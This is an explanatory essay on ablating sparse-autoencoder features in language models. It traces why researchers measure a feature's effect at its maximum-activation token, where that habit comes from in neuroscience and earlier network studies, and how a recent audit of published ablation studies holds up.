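# Ablating a feature at its maximum-activation token: origins, justification and alternatives

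## What ablating a feature at one token measures

Feature ablation is a technique from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers remove one component, called a feature, from a language model's internal state, let the model finish its computation, and compare the output with what the model produces when nothing is removed. If the output doesn't change, the feature probably had little effect at that point in the text. A feature is present at some tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model divides text) and absent at most others, and removing it can change the output a great deal at one token and hardly at all at the next. Researchers often remove it only at the token where it is strongest.

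### From the residual stream to a feature

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. At each position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in the model computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Anthropic, 2021) introduced this idea, according to course notes from the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while the MLP layers between them work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one raw score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Below, $h_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after some chosen layer.

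Individual activations inside a model rarely correspond to anything a person could name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps a little with the others. This works tolerably as long as few concepts are present at once.

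A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on a large collection of vectors from the model while the model itself stays fixed. In its standard form it computes

$$a(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h_t - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h}_t = b + \sum_f a_f(t)\, d_f .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation of feature $f$ at token $t$ is $a_f(t)$, and the feature fires there if $a_f(t)$ is above zero. The vector $d_f$ is the feature's decoder direction. It has length one and is the same at every token, so the activation alone measures how much of the feature is present. A trained SAE's dictionary is its full set of features. Many papers call a feature a latent.

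Training minimises $\lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_f a_f(t)$. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes activations towards zero, so that each token's vector is reconstructed from only a few features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each token, a variant called TopK. Dictionaries are much wider than the vectors they describe. The main one in *Towards Monosemanticity* has 4,096 features for 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

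Neither training objective includes a term for what the model then predicts. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE could therefore learn structure in the text that the network doesn't use in its own computation. Ablating a feature tests whether the network uses it.

### Subtracting one term

Zero ablation takes the feature's contribution out of the residual stream:

$$h_t \;\leftarrow\; h_t - a_f(t)\, d_f .$$

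The researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, passes $h_t$ through the encoder to get $a_f(t)$, subtracts $a_f(t)\,d_f$ from $h_t$, and runs the remaining layers as usual. Because $d_f$ has length one, the size of the edit equals the activation, so ablating a feature at activation 20 changes $h_t$ ten times as much as ablating the same feature at activation 2.

An SAE never reconstructs its input perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, make the leftover explicit by writing the vector as reconstruction plus error, $h_t = \hat{h}_t + \varepsilon_t$. Put that into the formula for ablation and the result is

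$$h_t - a_f(t)\, d_f \;=\; b + \sum_{g \neq f} a_g(t)\, d_g + \varepsilon_t .$$

Ablating feature $f$ leaves every other feature and the SAE's error in place. Replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction without $f$ would instead remove $a_f(t)\, d_f + \varepsilon_t$, so any effect on the output would mix the loss of the feature with the loss of everything the SAE failed to capture.

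The second part can easily be the larger one. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model, the error made up 1–15% of the variance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the layer 2 residual stream of the same model with its reconstruction, which raised perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens among which the model is choosing) from 25 to 40. Gao and colleagues estimated that, with the 16-million-feature SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The contribution of one feature among millions would be hard to see against disturbances of that size. Subtracting the single term avoids this problem, but leaves untouched any part of the concept that sits in $\varepsilon_t$ or in a neighbouring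 feature with a similar direction. A small effect therefore shows that the model did not need this term at this token, but the model may still have used the concept.

Cunningham and colleagues describe their ablation as reducing the vector along the feature's direction only until the feature stops firing. In their SAE, this is exactly the subtraction above, because the encoder and decoder share the same unit-length vectors. In most later SAEs, the encoder and decoder differ. The subtraction still removes the decoder's contribution for that feature, but the feature's activation may be nonzero when the edited vector is encoded again.

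Zero is also only one possible replacement value. When Marks and colleagues have two matched sentences, such as one beginning "The teacher" and one beginning "The teachers", they can replace a component's value in one sentence with its value in the other. When they have only a single text, they set the component to zero. This is a natural default for an SAE feature, since its value is zero at most tokens.

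### Logits, KL divergence and loss

The researcher now has predictions from the original model and the ablated model, and needs a readout, a quantity that measures the difference between them.

The most direct readout is the change in the logit of one chosen token. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fires on apostrophes and found that the logit of a following "s" dropped the most, which fits a feature that helps the model complete possessives and words like "let's". This readout requires knowing which token to watch. It can also change when no probability does, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and an ablation may lower every logit by the same amount. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, as does the closely related readout that Marks and colleagues use for grammatical agreement, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

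KL divergence compares the whole distribution instead. With $p_t$ for the next-token probabilities at position $t$ before ablation and $p'_t$ for those after it,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p'_t) = \sum_v p_t(v)\, \log \frac{p_t(v)}{p'_t(v)} ,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if nothing changed and positive otherwise.

The third common readout is the change in loss. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so this readout depends on the text as well as the model.

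A toy case shows how the three measures relate. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and ablation moves their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The difference between the logits shrinks from about 2.20 to 0.41. The loss rises by 0.41 if the text continues with the first token and falls by 1.39 if it continues with the second. The KL divergence is the average of these loss changes, weighted by the original probabilities, which is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 1.39 \approx 0.23$. It measures how far the predictions moved, whether or not they improved.

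In practice, ablating a feature can improve some predictions. When Bricken and colleagues removed a feature for Arabic script, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters and better at predicting a full stop. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, tracked the probability of the token the model had ranked first and found that ablation raised it in 46% of measurements. The typical signed change was therefore close to zero even though individual changes were not, so signed and unsigned measures can give quite different impressions of the same feature.

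### Where to remove, where to read, what to sample

A phrase like "the effect of ablating this feature" leaves three decisions unspecified: at which tokens the researcher ablates the feature, at which tokens they read the output, and how they obtained the examples.

Bricken and colleagues subtract the feature at every token of a passage, while Noël subtracts it at only one. This difference does not matter in the model Bricken and colleagues studied, which has one attention layer followed by one MLP. The SAE is applied to the MLP, after the only step that moves information between positions, so each prediction can depend only on the edit at its own position. In a deeper model, later attention layers carry the effects of an edit to later tokens. If a feature fires at five tokens of a sentence and the researcher removes it from all five, the change at the fifth also includes effects from removing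 it at the first four.

The measured effect of an ablation depends on the position where it is read, and it is easy to be off by one token. Suppose a feature fires on B in the sequence A, B, C. Ablating it there most immediately changes the model's prediction at B, which is its prediction of C. A display that marks each token by how well the model predicted it will therefore show the damage on C. Nothing before B can change, because these models process each token using only that token and earlier ones, but later predictions can change considerably. Noël removed features at one token in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer open model from Google, and compared the typical KL divergence three tokens later with that at the token itself. The ratio was 0.38 for features at layer 5 and 0.02 for features at layer 24, where the effect has only one layer left to spread through. Measuring only at the ablated token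 therefore misses a sizeable part of the effect of removing an early feature.

Features fire so rarely that researchers need a rule for choosing which tokens to sample. Those in the main dictionary of *Towards Monosemanticity* typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so a small random sample would usually contain no token on which a given feature fires. The rule need not refer to the feature being ablated. To find what drives a feature for closing parentheses, Cunningham and colleagues took 20 contexts in which that feature reached at least half its maximum activation, then ablated features in the layer below. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use the same subtraction as Noël but average over all the tokens on which the ablated feature fires.

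In statistics, an estimand is the quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. Two studies can use the same ablation formula and readout but have different estimands if one estimates the effect at a particular token and the other estimates an average effect.

### The peak-token convention

Noël describes the usual practice as measuring a feature at the token where it fires hardest. Written out, for a corpus $C$ of text that the researcher has run through the model,

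$$t^*_f = \arg\max_{t \in C} a_f(t), \qquad E_{\text{peak}}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{t^*_f} \,\|\, p'_{t^*_f}\big) .$$

The position $t^*_f$ is the peak token, or maximum-activation token. The researcher ablates the feature at this token, measures the effect at the same token, and reports that one number as the feature's effect. The same reasoning applies if another readout replaces KL divergence.

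This definition depends on both the corpus $C$ and the SAE. If more text is added to $C$, a new token may exceed the old maximum, and the ablation is then measured at that token instead. It also matters whether $C$ includes the special marker that many models place at the start of a text. Noël found that the vector there is unusually large and that the SAE reconstructs it badly, with a cosine similarity of 0.44 between input and reconstruction, against about 0.93 elsewhere. The choice of SAE matters because its encoder computes $a_f(t)$, and a matching feature in another SAE may peak at a different token.

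The peak is one of many positions where a feature fires. Noël examined published dictionaries on a corpus of 384 sequences of 512 tokens each. Features fired at a median of 103 positions, with individual dictionaries ranging from 31 to 367.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature of about that size fires at 100 of the 200,000 tokens in a corpus. A researcher ablates it at each of those 100 tokens separately and measures the KL divergence at the same token each time.

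| Activation | Number of tokens | KL divergence at each token |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.02 |

The peak token is the only one with activation 20, so under the convention this feature's reported effect is 0.50. The other 99 measurements are not used.

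## How the strongest activation became the place to look

Measuring a feature's effect at its peak token combines two practices that developed separately and can be used independently. The first is to describe a unit, such as a brain cell or an artificial neuron, by finding the input that activates it most. The second is to remove the unit and check what the brain or network then does worse.

### Preferred stimuli

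In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and listening to them fire over a loudspeaker. The cells did not respond to circular spots of light and dark. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the two had spent several hours on one cell when they slid a black dot into the projecting instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel later put it. The edge of the glass slide had cast a faint moving line onto the cat's retina, and the cell responded to lines at that angle, not to the dot.

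Hubel and Wiesel (1959) published their recordings in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, and a version of their procedure became routine. The experimenter shows bars or stripes at many angles, records how fast the cell fires for each, and labels the cell with the angle that makes it fire fastest. A plot of firing rate against angle is a tuning curve, and the stimulus at its peak is the cell's preferred stimulus. For a unit with activation $a(x)$ and a set $X$ of inputs to try, the preferred stimulus is

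$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} a(x) .$$

This is the same formula that defines the peak token, with stimuli in place of tokens.

The method suited the laboratory because experimenters could record from a cell for only a limited time. Most stimuli produced no response, so finding one that did was progress. High firing rates are also the easiest to tell apart from background noise. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) give this as the reason the peak has such intuitive appeal.

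Horace Barlow supplied a theoretical argument in a 1972 paper proposing a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He suggested that each high-level neuron stands for a particular pattern in the outside world, its trigger feature, and that rapid firing means high certainty that the pattern is present. If so, the strongest response is the best evidence of what a cell represents. The extreme case is the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. In a 2002 history of the idea, Charles Gross traced the name to a parable Jerry Lettvin told in the 1960s.

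Neuroscientists have also objected to judging a cell by its peak response. Butts and Goldman, crediting many earlier studies, point out that a cell is often most useful for telling similar stimuli apart on the slopes of its tuning curve. Turning a bar by one degree barely changes the firing rate at the peak, where the curve is flat, but changes it much more halfway down. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, report that Fisher information, a standard measure, is largest where the curve is steepest, while another measure, stimulus-specific information, is largest at the peak when the population of neurons is small and noisy.

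The slope argument doesn't apply directly to ablation, because it concerns small changes in the stimulus. Zero ablation removes the whole activation, which is largest at the peak. But the slope argument does undermine the assumption that the input with the strongest response is the most informative for every purpose.

### The search moves to artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can choose a much larger set $X$. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues (2009) used activation maximisation to search all possible images of a given overall brightness scale. This method holds the network's weights fixed, starts from some image, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The result need not resemble anything in the training data. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014) instead searched real images and displayed the patches that produced a unit's nine strongest responses.

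With language models, searching a dataset is the easier option because text can't be changed gradually as pixels can. Mor Geva and colleagues (2021) took units in a language model's MLP layers, retrieved the 25 passages from the training data that activated each one most, and asked people to describe any pattern they saw.

Steven Bills and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited this method and found that each score was based on ten examples, five containing some of the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random.

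To show what such a score can miss, they give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the mistake affects the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". That is very unlikely, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that matched their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the strings on which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons and found little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, for example, one can give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with the one it takes for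 a different year, and check whether the prediction changes to match. Since many of the explanations poorly described when the neurons fired, the audit isn't a clean test of whether a unit's strongest examples reveal its function. It also left open whether a single neuron was the right unit to study. But it did show that an explanation could score well on a neuron's strongest activations and still be a poor guide to what happens when someone intervenes on the neuron.

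### Removing units and looking for damage

Studying a part by removing it is an older method than recording from single cells. In 1861 Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe, and neuroscientists have since made deliberate lesions in animals to find out which abilities disappear. A lesion usually destroys many cells at once, whereas a researcher can remove exactly one unit from an artificial network and put it back afterwards. Engineers were already deleting units from trained networks to make them smaller, a technique called pruning.

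Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether the units with the clearest preferences are the ones that matter. They studied three image classifiers: a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on a much larger image collection (ImageNet). A unit was a single neuron in the digit network and a whole feature map in the other two, meaning the grid of values that one filter produces as it scans across the image.

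For each unit they computed a selectivity index, modelled on indices from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

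They then clamped the unit to zero and measured the loss on the test set. Writing $\ell(x)$ for the loss on image $x$ and $\ell_{-u}(x)$ for the loss with unit $u$ removed, the importance of $u$ is

$$\Delta(u) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big[\, \ell_{-u}(x) - \ell(x) \,\big] ,$$

where $D$ is the whole test set. There is no $\arg\max$ in this formula. Every image counts equally, including those on which the unit was already at zero and removing it changes nothing.

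Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In the ImageNet network, selective feature maps were no more important than unselective ones. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for a unit that carries information about several classes.

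Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on finding the best input for a unit, such as activation maximisation, "may be misleading". This goes a bit further than their experiment, because the selectivity index compares averages over whole classes and does not use a unit's single strongest input. They also acknowledged that they had tested selectivity only for classes, and that units selective for some narrower feature might behave differently. Most SAE features are narrow in this way, closer to "apostrophe before an s" than to "dog".

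### A dispute about where to read the damage

Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They agreed that removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it often substantially reduced accuracy on a few classes. The unit's selectivity predicted this loss reasonably well.

Both findings can be true, because the two groups were estimating different things. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a unit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on one class and doesn't affect the rest. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 points, so the unit looks irrelevant on average even though it is close to essential for that one class. By looking at single classes, Zhou and colleagues focused the measurement more on the inputs where a unit matters most, but they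 still averaged over all the images in a class and did not single out the one with the highest activation.

Later work makes the reply look less decisive. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review by Barrett, Morcos and Jakob Macke, reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest accuracy drop it causes in any class. Some selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant for every class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Matthew Leavitt and Morcos, bears more directly on the peak-token convention. It reports that when removing a selective unit hurts a particular class, that class is not always the one to which the unit responds most strongly. Accuracy on other classes can also rise enough to hide the loss. Removing a unit with a clear preference can therefore do the most damage on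 inputs other than those that activate it most strongly.

Other evidence is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos list studies in which ablating more selective units did more harm, including units selective for linguistic features or, in image networks, for orientation. They suspect that the findings disagree partly because single-unit ablation can show only what a trained network relies on, not what it needed in order to learn. Their own experiment instead penalised selectivity during training. Some of the resulting networks performed as well or better without it, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) treats this as a warning about the intuitive appeal of single-neuron properties in general.

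### Dashboards put examples and effects side by side

SAEs gave researchers thousands of units to describe, and they built web pages called dashboards to do it. Bricken and colleagues published one for every feature in their dictionaries. Each page lists texts on which the feature fires, shades each token by how strongly the feature activates on it, and shows which next tokens the feature makes more likely. In the same texts, it also underlines the tokens whose predictions change when the feature is ablated.

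These dashboards also showed examples below the peak, sorted into bands of activation from the maximum down towards zero. For the Arabic-script feature, Bricken and colleagues showed ablation effects in the top band and in a band about half as strong. The effects pointed the same way but were smaller in the weaker band. They were also wary of relying on top examples because their earlier work on neurons had concentrated on them, and many neurons that seem to respond to one thing at the top of their range respond to several further down. To avoid the same problem with features, they had an annotator score them in 11 equal bands between zero and the maximum.

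The maximum was still a convenient reference point. To show what the Arabic-script feature does when forced on, Bricken and colleagues fixed it at its highest observed value and sampled text from the model.

The software that lists top examples has already stored a text, a position and an activation for every feature. Ablating a feature at the first entry on its list takes one more run of the model, and the feature is certain to be active there, whereas it is almost never active at a token picked at random. Measuring separately at each token where the feature fires would take a further run per token. Someone who had ranked tokens by activation to label the features could easily go on to use the same ranking to measure them.

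This account of the last step is an inference from how the tools work. The closest to direct testimony is Noël's admission that an earlier draft of the same study didn't mention its use of top-activating tokens because "it did not look like a choice".

### How much of the lineage is documented

Noël describes the convention as an instinct "inherited from single-neuron neuroscience", but cites nothing for this, and the paper's reference list contains no study that records from single neurons. Noël gives a history only for ablation, tracing it through activation patching, in which a researcher replaces the activation of some model component, often with its value from another input, and observes the effect on the output. For choosing the maximum-activation token, the nearest precedent Noël names is a 2021 study of the language model BERT, which found that a unit's top examples can suggest an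 interpretation that fails on other data.

Other sources support parts of the claimed lineage. Morcos and colleagues tie the study of artificial neurons to the study of biological ones. They took their selectivity index from systems neuroscience, citing work on the macaque visual system, and they discuss recordings from brain cells and visualisations of network units as parts of one tradition. Bricken and colleagues connect artificial neurons to SAE features when they describe moving away from their earlier reliance on top examples.

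None of these works traces the practice of ablating features at their peak to neuroscientists' practice of characterising cells by preferred stimuli. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the same problem would lead people to the same solution anyway. Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to almost none of the stimuli they were shown, and SAE features are inactive on nearly every token. Researchers in both fields need to find the rare inputs that produce a response, and sorting inputs by response strength is an obvious way to do that.

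## Which tokens published ablation studies used

Noël calls the peak token the "near-universal" place to measure a feature's effect. The published evidence for this claim is an audit of five studies. At least four of them state where they ablate, and none is known to have ablated features only at their peak tokens.

### What the audit recorded

The audit covers five studies that zero-ablate one feature at a time and measure the size of the effect. Four are by Bricken et al., Marks et al., Gao et al. and Cho et al. The fifth is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024), which extracted features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For each study, Noël noted the readout, whether the researchers divided the effect by the size of the edit, and whether they reported the token position.

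The position entry is blank for four of the five studies. For Templeton and colleagues, it is "one curated token", meaning a token picked by hand for a case study. Noël still concludes that none of the five reports the position, which is consistent with that entry only if reporting the position means giving a general rule, not just naming the token in a worked example.

Noël also found no study that reported dividing the effect by the size of the edit. This matters most at the peak, because the size of the edit equals the activation, which is largest there. The invented feature from earlier had a KL divergence of 0.50 at activation 20 and 0.10 at activation 10, so its raw effect was five times as large at the peak. Per unit of activation, the effects were 0.025 and 0.010, a ratio of 2.5. The remaining factor of two came from the larger edit.

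A longer version of the audit also covers whether the dictionary contains near-duplicates of the ablated feature, which would leave part of the concept in place, and how directly the feature's direction feeds into the output logits. Noël found neither property reported with an ablation measurement, although Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. discuss in general terms how features split into similar ones in larger dictionaries.

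A blank in Noël's literature audit means that the sections reviewed do not state the practice. Noël expects that some researchers applied controls without reporting them. AI agents did part of the audit by reading the papers' PDFs, and Noël reports having confirmed each paper's methodology against the original.

The sample is small, and Noël does not explain how the candidates were found. Four other works were ruled out because they measure something different:

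- Makelov, Lange and Nanda edit two, four or six features at once.
- Two of the scores in SAEBench, a collection of SAE benchmarks, come from ablating several features per concept.
- Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues swap in values from another input and count how often the output changes to match.
- Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute the whole dictionary's reconstruction.

Cunningham and colleagues are in neither group, although they ablate single features and Noël cites their paper.

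A more basic problem with using the audit to support "near-universal" is that the phrase describes what researchers do, while the audit records what they write. A blank entry is compatible with ablating at the peak, at a random token or at every token. Even if all five entries had been blank, they would have shown only that researchers rarely report the position. The only use of the peak-token convention that Noël identifies is in Noël's own work before the final analysis.

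### Ablation throughout a passage

Bricken and colleagues subtract the feature at every token of a passage and record how the log-likelihood of each actual next token changes.

In their one-layer model, each of these changes affects only its own position, so a single run gives a separate effect for every token in the passage where the feature fires. If the passage contains the peak, the dashboard shows the effect there alongside the others.

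This suits Bricken and colleagues' purpose. Their criteria for a good dictionary include that people can interpret when a feature is active and what it does downstream, and that the two interpretations are consistent. Checking consistency means looking at which predictions change and whether those changes make sense for the feature. It doesn't require a single number for ranking features by importance, and the dashboards don't reduce the ablation effects to one.

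Marks and colleagues need to rank features because they are looking for the small set behind a behaviour. They compute an effect for each feature at each position in a text, estimating most of these effects from gradients because rerunning the model for every feature at every token would take too long. They combine the estimates differently depending on the text.

For grammatical agreement, they use sentences built from a template. The subject always occupies the same slot, as does the verb of a relative clause, so they can average across sentences one slot at a time. A feature may turn out to matter at the subject and nowhere else. In ordinary text, the tenth token has no fixed role and averaging by slot would be meaningless. There they add up a feature's effects over all positions in each text and then average over texts:

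$$\bar{E}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} E_f(i,t) ,$$

where $E_f(i,t)$ is the estimated effect of feature $f$ at position $t$ of text $i$, and $N$ is the number of texts.

Summing effects across tokens can reverse a ranking based on peaks. Suppose that in a typical text one feature has an effect of 0.30 at a single token, while another has an effect of 0.02 at each of twenty tokens. The first feature is fifteen times as important when measured at the peak, but the second ranks higher after summing, with 0.40 against 0.30. Effects can also be positive or negative, so a feature that helps the model at one position and hurts it equally at another can have a total effect of zero.

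Noël's audit leaves the position entry for Marks and colleagues blank, even though their method explicitly includes positions. The readout entry, KL divergence, is also doubtful, because the agreement experiments use the difference between two log-probabilities.

### Choosing the token before the feature

Gao and colleagues fix a position in a text, find every feature active there, and ablate those features one at a time, whatever their strength at that position. Under the peak-token convention, a researcher instead picks a feature first and then looks for its strongest token.

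Their question was how widely the effects of one feature spread over the vocabulary. After each ablation they record the change in every logit, at the ablated token and at later ones. They subtract the median change at each token, which removes any shift common to all the logits. The remaining changes form one long vector $v$ with $n$ entries, and the readout is

$$S(v) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\lVert v \rVert_1}{\lVert v \rVert_2}\right)^2 ,$$

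where $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert v \rVert_2$ is the vector's ordinary length. If only one entry is nonzero, $S$ equals $1/n$. If all entries have the same size, it equals 1. Roughly speaking, $S$ is the fraction of the vocabulary that the ablation affects.

In SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, this came to 10–14%. It was about 60% when Gao and colleagues instead ablated single channels of the residual stream, which are individual entries of the vector $h_t$. A vector of independent normal random numbers would give $2/\pi$, or about 64%. Ablating a feature therefore has a much more concentrated effect on the logits than ablating a channel, which disturbs them almost as diffusely as random noise would.

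Doubling every entry of $v$ doubles both norms and leaves $S$ unchanged. The readout therefore does not measure the size of an effect, which is why Noël enters "different axis" under normalisation for this study. A peak ablation would also get the same score as a weaker one that changed the same logits in the same proportions, so the choice of token would affect the score only if it affected the pattern of changes.

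Choosing the position first also changes which features get measured. If positions are drawn at random, a feature that fires on one token in a hundred will be measured a hundred times as often as one that fires on one in ten thousand. Most measurements will also come from ordinary firings. The invented feature above fires at 100 tokens, so a randomly drawn firing has a 1% chance of being its peak. The result describes the dictionary as a whole, weighted towards features that fire often, rather than the average effect of any particular feature.

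According to Noël, Templeton and colleagues also start from a token, but choose it by hand. This is reasonable in a case study, because someone who wants to know how a model completed a particular prompt has to ablate features on that prompt, whether or not their activations there are near their maximum. But the effect at a hand-picked token is weak evidence of a feature's usual effect, and the token may have been picked because the effect there was unusually clear. The token could also be the feature's peak in some corpus, but nothing in the audit entry suggests this.

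### Near the peak, and wherever the feature fires

Of these methods, the circuit analysis by Cunningham and colleagues is closest to the peak-token convention. They take the 20 contexts in which a target feature reaches at least half its maximum activation, ablate features in the layer below, and rank those features by how much each ablation reduces the target's activation. They then repeat the procedure on the highest-ranked features to go down another layer.

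Because the target's peak sets the range here, a feature in the layer below could be ablated on these contexts while firing far below its own maximum. The readout is also an activation inside the model, so it doesn't measure how much the model's predictions change.

A researcher could apply the same range to the ablated feature itself. The invented feature fires on 100 tokens, and the ten with an activation between 10 and 20 have an average KL divergence of 0.14. The KL divergence is 0.50 at the peak token and averages 0.032 over all 100 tokens. The choice of tokens can therefore change the reported effect by a factor of more than fifteen, even when the feature, ablation and readout stay the same.

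Cho and colleagues average over all tokens on which the feature fires. They study single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, and measure the change in that word's log-probability.

The blank entry for Cho and colleagues' paper is the hardest to explain. Noël describes the study as the closest published methodology to the audit paper's own, and reimplemented its method for detecting single-token features. The first version of Cho and colleagues' paper, public by 22 July 2026, already states that the effect is averaged over all firing positions, so a later revision does not explain the blank. Noël's paper was public by 13 August. The version of Cho and colleagues' paper online on 29 August gives the same rule.

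Noël may have looked for a single position and decided that an average did not qualify. Noël calls the result from Gao and colleagues an aggregate "not itself decomposed by position", which suggests this. But the caption to the audit table defines a blank as something the reviewed sections do not state, and by that definition the entry for Cho and colleagues is wrong.

Besides the rule for choosing tokens, it helps to know how many positions went into each average, and Noël recommends reporting this count along with the position. In one check on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues confirmed that each of 2,872 features fired on its word at least once in 4,096 sequences of text. If a feature fires exactly once, the average effect over firing tokens equals the effect at the peak. The two can differ only if the feature fires more than once.

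Cho and colleagues compare each single-token feature with five randomly chosen control features of similar typical activation. They measure the controls at the same positions as that feature, rather than at the controls' own peaks or across all the tokens where the controls fire. If a control is inactive at a shared position, ablating it there has no effect.

The table compares the methods. The entry for Templeton and colleagues relies on Noël's description.

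| Study | Where the feature is removed | What is measured | How the tokens are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Every token of a passage | Log-likelihood of each next token in the passage | Passages from several bands of the feature's activation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Contexts chosen for a feature one layer up | Activation of that higher feature | 20 contexts with the higher feature between half its maximum and its maximum |
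| Marks and colleagues | Each position separately, mostly by estimate | The prediction under study, such as "is" against "are" | All positions, kept apart by slot or summed over each text |
| Gao and colleagues | One token | How widely logit changes spread, there and at later tokens | Position first, then every feature active there |
| Templeton and colleagues | One token | Effect of setting the feature to zero | By hand, for a case study |
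| Cho and colleagues | Tokens where the feature fires | Log-probability of the feature's own word | All firing tokens in the evaluation text |
| Noël | Up to six tokens per feature | KL divergence at the token and shortly after | The feature's strongest tokens, or positions shared between SAEs |

### How far "near-universal" holds up

Ablating at the maximum-activation token was not a "near-universal" way of measuring ablation effects in these studies. Even Noël's own experiments use up to six strong tokens per feature, although one analysis also looks at the single strongest token. Outside the five audited papers, at least one published study that interprets features through their weights does ablate them at the peak.

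The claim could be more accurate for informal work. A researcher exploring a dictionary in a notebook may well ablate a feature at the first example on its list and never publish the result. Noël's earlier draft shows how easily a writer can leave out the choice of token. Testing this would require checking a larger sample of papers and the code released with them, which has to specify a position even when the text doesn't.

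There is much better support for the weaker claim that researchers commonly use strong activations to decide what to look at. Bricken and colleagues' dashboards begin with the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and Cunningham and colleagues restrict their contexts to the upper half of a feature's range. Cho and colleagues identify and count single-token features by taking the 20 tokens on which a feature fires most strongly and requiring, among other things, that the second-highest activation be at most 70% of the highest.

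This doesn't commit them to ablating at those tokens. For the causal experiments, Cho and colleagues drop the activation-based test and pick features whose decoder direction is unusually close to the model's vector for one word. They then measure the effect wherever the feature fires. Bricken and colleagues may select a passage because a feature is strong somewhere in it, but they remove the feature from all of the passage's tokens, including those where it is weak.

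Selecting passages by their peak activation and ablating only at the peak also lead to different errors. The first gives an unrepresentative sample of contexts, but ablating throughout each passage still yields some measurements at lower activations. Ablating only at the peak yields none, so the data can't show whether the effect would have been smaller, or of a different kind, at other tokens. Adding passages from lower activation bands, as Bricken and colleagues do, reduces the sampling error, but only measuring at more tokens can fix the error from ablating at the peak alone.

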